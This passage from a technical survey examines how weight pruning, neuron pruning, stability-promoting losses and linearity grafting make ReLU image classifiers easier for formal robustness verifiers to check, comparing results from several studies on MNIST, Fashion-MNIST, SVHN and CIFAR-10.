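At the heaviest setting, Guidotti and colleagues removed either 90% of the weights or about 75% of the neurons in the smaller network and 80% in the larger. They also kept an unpruned version trained with the heavy penalty on the scales.

### Results with exact verifiers

The three verifiers were Marabou, the successor to *Reluplex*; MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues; and ERAN, which computes a relaxation and then calls a mixed-integer solver. Each had 600 seconds per problem at ε = 0.1. The test set had 20 images, chosen so that a simple attack had the same outcome on every version of a network. Marabou, which can only search for one wrong class at a time, had 19 problems. A problem counts as solved if the verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so the number solved does not measure provable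 accuracy.

The results for the smaller MNIST network at the heaviest setting were:

| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Test accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on scales, no pruning | 112 | 52,896 | 96.1% | 0* | 15* | 20 |
| Weight pruning | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5* | 14 |
| Neuron pruning | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16* | 20 |

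An asterisk marks counts affected by numerical failures, which Guidotti and colleagues treated as timeouts.

The neuron-pruned network has almost twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one, yet all three verifiers solved more problems on it. Its 27 ReLUs allow at most 2²⁷ (about 134 million) combinations of active and inactive neurons, compared with 2¹¹² for 112 ReLUs. Most of its weights don't add combinations. The sizes imply that 12 neurons survive in the first layer, and their connections to the 784 pixels account for 9,408 of the 9,624 weights.

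The second row shows that a network can become easier to verify without anyone explicitly deleting its neurons. The penalised network is nominally as large as the unpruned one, but ERAN solved all 20 problems on it. Guidotti and colleagues checked the log files of Gurobi, the solver inside MIPVerify. The problem had less than a quarter as many integer variables for the neuron-pruned and penalised networks as for the weight-pruned network. They attribute this to the solver dropping any neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. With the much weaker penalties of the lighter settings, the unpruned networks stayed about as hard to verify as before.

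At the heaviest pruning setting, every verifier solved at least as many problems after neuron pruning as after weight pruning, on both datasets and both network sizes. Lighter pruning helped less. With half the neurons removed from the smaller MNIST network, Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN solved 5, 15 and 17 problems, respectively. With 70% of the weights removed instead, ERAN solved 7 and the other two solved none. Removing half the neurons from the larger MNIST network left 111, about as many as the smaller one has before pruning, and the three verifiers solved only one problem in total. The number of remaining neurons therefore seems to matter more than the share removed. Guidotti and colleagues did not train a 27-neuron network from scratch, so their results do not show whether pruning a larger network is better than starting with a small one.

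### Comparing at equal accuracy

Removing 90% of the weights left test accuracy unchanged, while removing three quarters of the neurons lowered it by three percentage points. Removing even more weights might have kept accuracy acceptable, and removing enough of them eliminates neurons too.

Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, measured how many integer variables each kind of pruning eliminates. They trained more than 1,000 networks to approximate numerical functions and used mixed-integer solvers to find the minimum or maximum of each network's output. On their test function, removing 60% of the neurons eliminated 56% to 61% of the integer variables. Removing 90% of the weights eliminated only 24% to 45%, and removing 99% eliminated 61% to 98%. Removing weights usually eliminated a larger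 share of the variables in narrow layers, where each neuron has fewer incoming weights to lose.

Removing 80% of the neurons or 99% of the weights made the largest networks solvable within two hours. But when Lastruccio and colleagues compared solving time at a given accuracy, weight pruning was often among the best options, and neuron pruning by magnitude rarely was. Neuron pruning did better when a penalty during training had already concentrated the small weights in particular neurons. On a second task, a model of a chemical plant, weight pruning gave most of the best combinations of speed and accuracy. The networks had only two inputs and the task was not a robustness proof, so the percentages may not carry over to image classifiers. The results do suggest that the advantage neuron pruning has when equal percentages are removed can disappear when networks are compared at equal accuracy.

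Both kinds of pruning also tighten the relaxation. In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's range is

u − l = Σ|w|·(u_prev − l_prev)

and a ReLU never makes a range wider. Setting a weight to zero removes one term from the sum, so no range in that layer or any later one can grow. Lastruccio and colleagues prove this for pruning alone. Fine-tuning could widen the ranges again, although in their experiments they stayed narrower.

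Pruning a weight can narrow the range of a ReLU's input and still make the ReLU unstable, because it can also shift the range. Suppose the input is 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, with x₁ in [0.8, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. Its range is [1.1, 2.5], so the ReLU is stable. Removing the first weight narrows the range to [−0.5, 0.5], which makes the ReLU unstable. Magnitude pruning makes large shifts less likely because it removes the smallest weights.

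Removing neurons can also speed up a solver without reducing the number of subproblems it examines. Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, used Gurobi to search for adversarial examples on MNIST before and after neuron pruning, with three runs per network. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, pruning cut the time from 35–39 seconds to 16–18. The solver still examined about 3,000 subproblems but solved each one faster. With two layers of 200 neurons, two of the three unpruned runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds and the third took 782 seconds. After pruning, all three finished in 19 to 28 seconds, with accuracy still around 98%.

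Cacciola and colleagues expect weight pruning to work less well with Gurobi for another reason. Recent versions of the solver detect a neural network inside a larger problem and apply special methods to tighten its bounds. The scattered zeros left by weight pruning could hide that structure, though they did not test this.

### When arithmetic sets the running time

Guidotti and colleagues also timed the incomplete version of ERAN, which computes bounds without calling the mixed-integer solver. For the smaller MNIST network at the heaviest setting, the weight-pruned version was now faster to verify than the neuron-pruned one, at 0.23 seconds per image compared with 0.40. The unpruned network took 2.12 seconds.

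These times are almost proportional to the number of weights. The neuron-pruned network has 18% of the original weights and took 19% of the original time. The weight-pruned network has 10% of the weights and took 11% of the time. Bound propagation does no splitting, so its running time depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic in each layer and much less on the number of unstable ReLUs.

Runs were faster after weight pruning than after neuron pruning in all six MNIST comparisons, but in only two of the six on Fashion-MNIST. At the heaviest setting, the larger Fashion-MNIST network took 1.18 seconds after weight pruning and 0.74 seconds after neuron pruning. The weight counts were the same for both datasets, so the amount of arithmetic does not fully explain the run times. Guidotti and colleagues report only run times for this version of ERAN, not how many images it proved robust.

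### Numerical failures

Some runs on the sparse networks failed. MIPVerify returned "not a number" values, and Marabou sometimes stopped at once and reported that the query had no solution. Marabou's error is more dangerous because "no solution" means that no counterexample exists, which amounts to a proof of robustness. Running the network on a false counterexample quickly exposes it, but there is no such quick check for a false proof.

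Guidotti and colleagues attribute the failures to badly conditioned matrices, in which small rounding errors can cause large errors in the solution. MIPVerify's developers confirmed this was the problem in Gurobi, but Guidotti and colleagues only suspect it in Marabou. Rounding is unavoidable in floating-point arithmetic, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that even the order of operations can change the result.

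Near-zero values may cause more of these failures than exact zeros. Seven of the eight sets of runs in which Marabou failed this way involved networks trained with the penalty on the scales but not pruned. In those networks, many scales are probably tiny without being exactly zero. Folding multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by its scale, so a tiny scale leaves very small coefficients next to ordinary ones. Tjeng and colleagues had expected pruning to reduce numerical trouble by removing such coefficients. If these coefficients are the cause, deleting the neurons with tiny scales before folding should help, but MIPVerify also failed on some neuron-pruned networks.

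The failures also make some comparisons uncertain. On the larger MNIST network at the heaviest setting, MIPVerify solved 17 problems on the penalised but unpruned version and 14 on the neuron-pruned one. In both cases some runs failed and were counted as timeouts, so numerical errors may explain the difference.

### Robustness after pruning

The effect of pruning on attack accuracy was mixed. Guidotti and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a simpler relative of PGD that moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step. At the heaviest setting:

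| Network | Unpruned | Weight pruning | Neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller | 32.2% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| MNIST, larger | 36.0% | 40.5% | 15.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, smaller | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger | 3.9% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

On MNIST, neuron pruning roughly halved accuracy under attack, while weight pruning raised it slightly. Guidotti and colleagues describe the Fashion-MNIST results as the opposite, but the differences there are at most a few points, and all the networks had almost no robustness. They suggest that adversarial training could make the effect of pruning more predictable, since their fine-tuning did nothing to preserve robustness.

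Even before pruning, the MNIST networks misclassified about two thirds of the test images under a single-step attack. PGD usually finds more mistakes than a single step, so their true adversarial accuracy is probably lower. The adversarially trained network of Xiao and colleagues kept about 95% accuracy under PGD at the same ε. Guidotti and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that neuron pruning helps exact verifiers reach an answer, but it provides little evidence about how many images a pruned network could be proved robust on.

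### Searching a pruned copy for counterexamples

Even when the network being verified cannot be replaced, a pruned copy can help find counterexamples for it. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, which introduced this method, also compares removing weights with removing whole neurons. The experiment covered 160 problems on small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, each with a 300-second limit. The table gives the share of problems on which searching the copy was faster than searching the original, not counting fine-tuning time.

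| Share removed | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no fine-tuning | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Weights, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Neurons, no fine-tuning | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons, fine-tuned | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

*Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* searches a pruned copy of a network for counterexamples to the original. Removing neurons worked better than removing weights at pruning rates up to 50%, but it led to more timeouts at every rate. At higher rates, removing weights was clearly better. The copy has to make the same mistakes as the original, and a network that has lost most of its neurons and then learned new weights may make different ones. This would explain why fine-tuning hurts after neuron pruning, although it restores accuracy. When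 the time for fine-tuning was included, searching the original directly was generally faster. If the search of the copy finds nothing, the original may still have a counterexample, so the method cannot prove that none exists.

Pruning can also make a proof harder to reuse. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that tries parts of the original network's proof on a compressed version. Many parts remained valid when the compression only stored the weights less precisely. Pruning changed the pattern of active and inactive neurons more, and finding a new proof took longer.

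### Removing neurons without changing the answer

The methods so far change what the network computes. A verifier can also simplify its own problem by removing stable neurons, which it doesn't need for the image it is checking. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents a tool that does this before verification starts. The tool deletes neurons that are always inactive and merges those that are always active into a smaller group, with at most as many neurons as the next layer. It starts at the last hidden layer, which is followed by the small output layer, and works backwards.

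The reduced network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input in the box, so a proof for one holds for the other. It had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average. Two exact verifiers ran about 1.5 times faster with it, and the incomplete verifier PRIMA ran twice as fast and verified 60.6% more images. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in ReLUs, probably because stable neurons never needed splitting.

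Removing stable neurons matters more in semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is tighter than the triangle but slower to compute. It describes a ReLU by the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z and the equation h(h − z) = 0. It uses a matrix with an entry for every product of two variables, so the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. For two layers of 100 neurons, the matrix has 201 rows and columns, or 40,401 entries. If only 40 neurons per layer are unstable and the rest are removed, it has 6,561 entries.

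*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) recommends this step because it shrinks the problem and avoids relaxing neurons whose behaviour is already known. In practice, it can also have a drawback. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) save time by using a separate matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. Replacing an active neuron with its linear formula creates products of variables from more distant layers that have no entry in any of these matrices. They put linear bounds on those products instead, which loosens the relaxation.

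On an adversarially trained MNIST network, removing the active neurons cut a semidefinite verifier's running time by more than 60% when active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by at least 1.5 to 1. The bound loosened less when more neurons were stable. But the verifier, which also handles all wrong classes in one problem, proved only 25 of the 96 correctly classified images robust on this network, while an earlier semidefinite method proved 41. On a larger network, it proved 71 of 100 images robust, compared with 56 for the earlier method, in less than half the time. Training that makes more neurons stable should therefore help semidefinite verifiers as well as mixed-integer ones.

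## Can a network be trained so that fewer ReLUs need splitting?

L1 regularisation and weight pruning reduce the number of unstable ReLUs only as a side effect. Xiao and colleagues also tried a loss term that penalises unstable ReLUs directly. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this term cut the average number of unstable ReLUs per image from 278 to 101 and made solving 13 times faster, while test accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the speed-up was smaller and accuracy fell more.

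### The ReLU stability loss

A ReLU is stable when the bounds l and u on its input have the same sign, so sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one. Rewarding this product directly has almost no effect on training, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in that weight would change the loss. A tiny change almost never moves a bound across zero, so the product stays the same and its gradient is zero.

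Xiao and colleagues replaced the sign test with a smooth function, the ReLU stability loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and the product u·l is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable. Three pairs of bounds show how the loss behaves:

| Bounds (l, u) | u·l | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), unstable | −1 | −tanh(0) = 0 |
| (−2, 2), unstable | −4 | −tanh(−3) ≈ 1 |
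| (1, 3), stable | 3 | −tanh(4) ≈ −1 |

Training adds this term for every ReLU to the adversarial loss, with the same weight for each. That weight was 0.00012 for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

The gradient is larger in magnitude for the bound nearer to zero, because the derivative with respect to l is proportional to u and the derivative with respect to u is proportional to l. For a ReLU with bounds (−0.2, 2), it is ten times as large for l as for u. This ReLU is already active over most of its range, and training tends to make it always active.

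The loss has little effect on very unstable ReLUs, because tanh is almost flat far from zero. At (−2, 2) the gradient is only about 2% as large as at (−1, 1). The loss also depends on the size of the bounds, not only their signs. A ReLU with bounds (−0.01, 0.01) is unstable, but its loss is −0.76, the same as for a ReLU that is barely stable. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking a neuron's range without reducing the number of splits the verifier needs.

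### Estimating the bounds during training

Computing the loss requires bounds for every ReLU on every training image, and solving linear programs to get them would take far too long. Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications and lets gradients pass through. The ranges it produces always contain the true ones, so the loss penalises every unstable ReLU. Because these ranges are often wider than the true ones, the loss also penalises some stable ReLUs whose estimated range includes zero. Penalising those stable ReLUs restricts the network without helping a verifier that computes tighter bounds.

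Xiao and colleagues improved the estimates of neurons' ranges by using the formulas of neurons that are always active. Suppose z₀ lies in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons compute ReLU(z₀ + 2) and ReLU(2 − z₀). Their ranges are [2, 3] and [1, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [3, 5]. But both inputs are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the sum is (z₀ + 2) + (2 − z₀), which is exactly 4. In the third layer of an MNIST network trained with the stability loss, this improvement reduced the overestimate of unstable ReLUs from 128.5% to 29.4%. It also needs much more memory, so on CIFAR-10 they had to process 16 images at a time instead of 128.

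The tighter bounds barely changed provable accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1, from 94.32% with plain interval arithmetic to 94.33%. They mattered more at ε = 0.2, where the network trained with plain bounds had 217 unstable ReLUs per image, more than the 198 of a network trained without the stability loss, and its provable accuracy was about a point lower.

### What the loss added

For each dataset and radius, Xiao and colleagues compared two networks. The control was trained with adversarial training and all the sparsity and pruning steps described earlier, and the other was trained the same way but with the stability loss added. The verifier had 120 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. Each cell gives the control's result first, then the result with the stability loss.

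| Dataset and ε | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Provable accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 95.12 → 95.13 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 93.14 → 93.14 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 91.64 → 92.05 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 |
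| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 51.58 → 49.92 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 31.28 → 26.78 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 |

Solving became 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. The speedup was smaller for building and solving together. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, the stability loss reduced the total from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds per image, a threefold improvement.

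A heavier penalty speeds up verification more. When the weight on the stability loss was raised to 0.0005, an MNIST network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the loss, and the verifier ran 65 times faster. Test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier left about five of the 10,000 images undecided for the network trained with the stability loss, so its true adversarial accuracy is between 94.33% and 94.38%. The control network's is between 91.58% and 94.45%. The two networks may therefore be equally robust, and the stability loss may only have helped the verifier finish more proofs.

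For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the stability loss nearly tripled provable accuracy, but test accuracy fell by ten points and accuracy under attack by more than four. The verifier's counterexamples show that the true adversarial accuracy of the network trained with this loss is at most 22.74%. The control's could be as high as 31.28%, so the network that is easier to verify may be less robust.

The number of unstable ReLUs again did not reliably predict solve time. This CIFAR-10 network had 54 per image and took 22 seconds to solve, while the MNIST network at ε = 0.1 had 101 and took half a second. Scaling up also shifted the bottleneck from solving to building. A six-layer MNIST network trained with the stability loss at ε = 0.1 took 0.27 seconds to solve but 157 seconds to build.

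A ReLU's stability depends on the radius, so someone who trained a network for ε = 0.1 and later wants proofs for ε = 0.2 may have to train again.

### Batch normalisation and the normalised loss

The networks of Xiao and colleagues had no batch normalisation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found that deep pruned networks needed batch normalisation to train successfully, but that the stability loss then had little effect. The stability loss also sends gradients to γ, the learned scale in batch normalisation. Reducing γ shrinks both the neuron's range and its influence on the network, which interferes with ordinary training.

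Li and colleagues therefore divided the product of the bounds by the square of the scale:

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²)

They also stopped this term from sending gradients to γ. Dividing l·u by γ² doesn't change its sign, so the loss still separates stable from unstable ReLUs, but scaling the bounds and γ together no longer changes the loss. For example, bounds of (−0.1, 0.1) with γ = 0.1 give a loss of 0, the same as (−1, 1) with γ = 1. The original loss would be −0.76 for bounds of (−0.1, 0.1).

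For the same unstable bounds, the normalised loss is higher when γ is small, so it most strongly penalises the neurons that can be removed with the least effect on the network. In pruning experiments with certified training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, provable accuracy was 51.2% with the normalised loss and 46.3% with the original.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

Linearity grafting, introduced by Tianlong Chen and colleagues in 2022, replaces a ReLU with a linear function p·z + q instead of encouraging it to become stable. The slope p and the constant q are learned during training. The verifier never has to split or relax a grafted neuron, whatever the radius. The ReLU pruning of Xiao and colleagues is a special case in which the slope is either 0 or 1 and the constant is 0.

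The 2022 method grafts neurons that are often unstable but seem to matter little to the network's output. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead graft the unstable neurons that loosen the verifier's bounds most. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its range, u − l, by the largest absolute value among its weights to the next layer. They graft high-scoring neurons, working backwards from the last layers, and then fine-tune the network with adversarial training. They aim to reduce the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within the box.

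Han and Kim also propose a slope loss as an alternative to the stability loss. They designed it to push the slope of the triangle relaxation's upper line, u/(u − l), away from ½. This slope is near 1 for a ReLU that is almost always active and near 0 for one that is almost always inactive. Unlike u·l, the slope depends only on the ratio of the bounds, so it is ½ for both (−1, 1) and (−0.01, 0.01).

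Han and Kim tested the combinations on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with L1 regularisation and 30% of the weights pruned. They measured provable accuracy on the first 1,000 test images, allowing 300 seconds for each.

| Neurons chosen by | Added loss | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | ReLU stability | 77.04% | 61.60% | 41.30% | 6.73% |
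| 2022 method | Slope | 75.37% | 60.52% | 45.40% | 4.60% |
| Han and Kim | ReLU stability | 71.55% | 56.71% | 49.70% | 5.83% |
| Han and Kim | Slope | 69.14% | 55.88% | 50.60% | 2.94% |

With adversarial training alone, the same architecture had 86.76% test accuracy and 73.98% attack accuracy, but only 1.5% provable accuracy. Grafting greatly increased provable accuracy, but each gain in the table came with lower test and attack accuracy. Changing the choice of neurons made more difference than changing the loss.

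The evidence for the scoring rule itself is weaker. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Han and Kim compared grafting the highest-scoring neurons with grafting the lowest-scoring ones. The local Lipschitz constant was 65.95 with adversarial training and no grafting, 16.63 with the highest-scoring neurons grafted, and 17.49 with the lowest-scoring ones grafted, so grafting mattered far more on that network than the choice of neurons. Provable accuracy was 52.0% with the highest-scoring neurons and 51.7% with the lowest-scoring ones, a difference of three images in 1,000.

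### Does stability make the network too simple?

If every ReLU is stable in the box around an image, the network is a linear function on that box, and verifying it takes one calculation per wrong class. Li and colleagues object that such a network loses the nonlinearity that makes it accurate, so increasing stability reduces expressiveness.

A network can be linear on each box and still be nonlinear overall, because a neuron can be active throughout one box and inactive throughout another. If two boxes overlap, a neuron that is stable in both must be either active in both or inactive in both. But at ε = 0.1, the boxes around two images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.2, and images of different digits nearly always differ by more than that in at least one pixel. The network can therefore use different linear functions for different digits.

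On MNIST, a network trained with the stability loss at ε = 0.1 still had a test accuracy of 98.68%, with about 2% of its 4,804 ReLUs unstable on an average image. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most networks have more capacity than they need, so they can become simpler without losing much accuracy.

But reducing the number of unstable ReLUs too far can make a network less robust, as happened with an MNIST network in Han and Kim's experiments. With their neuron selection and slope loss, only 0.25% of its ReLUs were unstable, and its test accuracy was 97.65%. Its accuracy under attack was 86.65%, and its provable accuracy was 81.8%. A network made with the 2022 method and the stability loss had 5.05% unstable ReLUs, but its accuracy under attack was 97.70% and its provable accuracy was 95.3%. The verifier could prove robustness for fewer inputs on the first network because it was robust on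 fewer of them.

The objection is stronger for photographs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, test accuracy fell by ten points while the number of unstable ReLUs fell from 666 to 54. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one.

### Optimising a finished network

*VNN* describes a way to make a trained network easier to verify. The method solves a linear program for each layer in turn to find the weights and biases with the smallest sum of absolute values. The modified network must assign every image in a validation set the same class as before. The program can also require the correct class to outscore the others by a chosen margin.

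With the earlier layers fixed, the values entering a layer are known for each validation image, so each neuron's weighted sum is linear in the unknown weights. The ReLUs would normally make the problem nonlinear, but the program avoids this by requiring every neuron to keep its previous state, active or inactive, on each validation image. This fixes the neuron's state only at the image, so its ReLU may still be unstable in the surrounding box. Any gain in stability must come indirectly, from smaller weights that narrow the ranges.

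For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, an incomplete verifier proved robustness for 3.5% of the 200 MNIST test images before the optimisation and 70% afterwards, at a radius of 0.03. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the share rose only from 0% to 3%.

The exact verifier Marabou was practical only on the smallest network, which has two layers of 50 neurons. On larger networks, more than three quarters of the queries timed out. For the smallest network, Marabou ran 1,800 queries, one for every combination of test image and wrong class, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The optimisation reduced timeouts from 954 to 288 and raised the number of proofs from 41 to 1,237. In 269 queries, Marabou found a counterexample for the original network but proved the optimised one robust, so the method made the network more robust as well as easier to verify.

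### Finding stable neurons during the proof

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong et al.) presents VeriStable, a verifier that leaves the network unchanged and looks for stable neurons during its search. Each time VeriStable fixes a neuron as active or inactive, it tightens the bounds to find other neurons that have become stable on the remaining inputs, so it doesn't need to split them.

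Duong and colleagues tested this on 51 difficult MNIST problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. VeriStable's base verifier solved 4, and adding the search for stable neurons raised this to 6. This addition helped much more when the verifier also explored many branches in parallel, raising the total from 14 to 38. Occasionally restarting the verifier's search, while keeping the information already learned, raised it to 48. The set leaves out problems that no verifier had solved, so the share solved looks higher than it otherwise would.

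Looking for stable neurons during the proof takes time, and most of the benefit comes early in the search, when removing one split also removes everything below it. This can be combined with training for stability, since a network with fewer unstable ReLUs leaves less for the verifier to search.

### Adding instability without changing the function

Training for stability changes the network's function, so it is hard to tell how much of a speed-up comes from stability itself. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) provides a cleaner test with ReluSplitter, a tool that replaces stable ReLUs with unstable ones while keeping the network's output exactly the same for every input.

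Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z ranges over [3, 7], so its ReLU is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside the range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two new ones:

n₁ = ReLU(z − 4.5) and n₂ = ReLU(4.5 − z)

The inputs to n₁ and n₂ range over [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5], so both neurons are unstable. A third neuron in an added layer computes ReLU(n₁ − n₂ + 4.5). If z is above 4.5, n₁ is z − 4.5 and n₂ is zero. If z is below 4.5, n₁ is zero and n₂ is 4.5 − z. Either way, n₁ − n₂ + 4.5 equals z, so the third neuron gives the same output as the original.

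Two extra unstable ReLUs nominally quadruple the number of cases, but only two of the four combinations are possible here because n₁ is active exactly when n₂ is inactive. Proofs still slowed by an average factor of more than five on a set of fully connected MNIST networks. On convolutional and residual networks, some problems that verifiers had solved in under 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200 seconds.

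The original and altered networks have the same true adversarial accuracy, so differences in robustness cannot explain the slowdown. The extra neurons and added layer probably cause some of it, since they give the verifier more to compute.

Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition included ReluSplitter problems in its extended track, which holds benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include in the main track. Li and Nguyen proposed the benchmark and built it from problems in earlier competitions, including some on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. They gave the altered versions three times the original time limit.

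## How much can be pruned before provable accuracy falls?

The limit depends on the training method and on how much loss of test accuracy is acceptable. Adversarially trained networks had the highest provable accuracy when they kept only 3% of their convolutional weights, but on CIFAR-10 these networks lost 20 percentage points of test accuracy. With certified training, larger networks kept their provable accuracy when 90% of their weights were pruned and lost part of it at 99%. In MNIST networks trained without adversarial inputs and held to a fixed test accuracy, the number of robustness proofs began to fall once more than half the weights were pruned.

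### Pruning in rounds

Li and colleagues, who proposed the normalised stability loss, compared nine pruning methods on one convolutional network, which they chose as the largest that an exact verifier could handle on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It has five convolutional layers, each with batch normalisation, and two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 images, the layer sizes they list give about 76,000 ReLUs, 16 times as many as in the MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues. They also give about 0.67 million weights, although Li and colleagues state 6.7 million parameters.

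Their procedure comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that can match it when trained alone from the same starting weights. For weight pruning, it works as follows:

1. Train the network for 200 passes over the training images.
2. Set 20% of the remaining convolutional weights to zero, in the standard version those with the smallest magnitude.
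3. Reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and train again.
4. Repeat until there have been 16 rounds of pruning.

Each round of pruning keeps 80% of the remaining weights in the layers it prunes, so 16 rounds leave 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of those weights. Pruning leaves the fully connected layers intact, and they hold almost a third of the network's weights, so a network with "3% remaining" still has about a third of all its weights.

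Each round of channel pruning removes about 11% of the remaining channels, so nine rounds leave 35%. Network slimming, the better of the two channel methods, penalises the batch normalisation scales and removes the channels with the smallest scales. Guidotti and colleagues did the same with neurons.

Resetting the weights seemed to matter. When Li and colleagues kept the trained weights and fine-tuned them, provable accuracy tended to collapse by the third round, with about half the convolutional weights left. But in those runs they also did not restore the initial learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, so the steps may have been too small for the network to recover.

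Li and colleagues used Beta-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, with a limit of 300 seconds for each of 200 test images. They verified the network from every round and reported the one with the highest provable accuracy, which favours pruning somewhat.

### Adversarial training: more proofs, lower accuracy

The table compares the unpruned networks with those pruned by weight magnitude or by network slimming. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house-number digits. Li and colleagues trained each network once, using a refined version of the fast gradient sign method.

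| Dataset and ε | Version | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Provable accuracy | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 278.9 |
| | 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135.3 |
| | 35% of channels left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 72.9 |
| SVHN, 2/255 | Unpruned | 94.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% | 294.2 |
| | 3% of weights left | 92.3% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 188.3 |
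| | 35% of channels left | 89.7% | 78.7% | 35.5% | 151.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Unpruned | 85.2% | 81.2% | 1.5% | 298.3 |
| | 3% of weights left | 80.2% | 75.3% | 39.0% | 85.9 |
| | 35% of channels left | 80.7% | 78.3% | 31.0% | 105.0 |

On CIFAR-10, channel pruning raised the number of images proved robust from 3 to 52 out of 200, a gain of 24.5 percentage points, but test accuracy fell by 25.5 points and attack accuracy by 19. Attack accuracy fell in all six comparisons, so the extra proofs probably came from easier verification rather than greater robustness. The share of unstable ReLUs generally fell as pruning went on, which is consistent with this explanation.

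Pruning did much less harm on the other two datasets. On SVHN, removing 97% of the convolutional weights lowered test accuracy by 2.5 points but raised provable accuracy by 29 points. The network probably had more spare capacity for digits than for photographs of animals and vehicles.

These runs did not reach the point where provable accuracy starts to fall. For all seven weight-pruning methods, on all three datasets, provable accuracy was highest with 3% of the weights left, the lowest share tried. More pruning might have given more proofs, but provable accuracy can never exceed test accuracy, which was already falling.

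On CIFAR-10, the choice of weights to remove made little difference. The seven methods, which included rules based on magnitude, loss and stability, gave provable accuracies between 22.5% and 25.0%, a spread of five images.

Channel pruning may lower accuracy partly because it fixes the removed neurons' outputs at zero. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, 2022) suggests that this can restrict a network too much.

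### Certified training: smaller gains without the accuracy loss

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with certified training and averaged the results over five runs. Provable accuracy started much higher and rose less, but test accuracy also rose. The pruned networks below combine magnitude pruning with the normalised stability loss.

| Dataset and ε | Weights left | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy |
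|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 21% | 54.1% → 62.2% | 43.0% → 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51% | 36.1% → 39.0% | 29.3% → 31.5% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | 8% | 76.3% → 86.0% | 62.0% → 68.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 5% | 77.2% → 80.5% | 68.8% → 74.0% |

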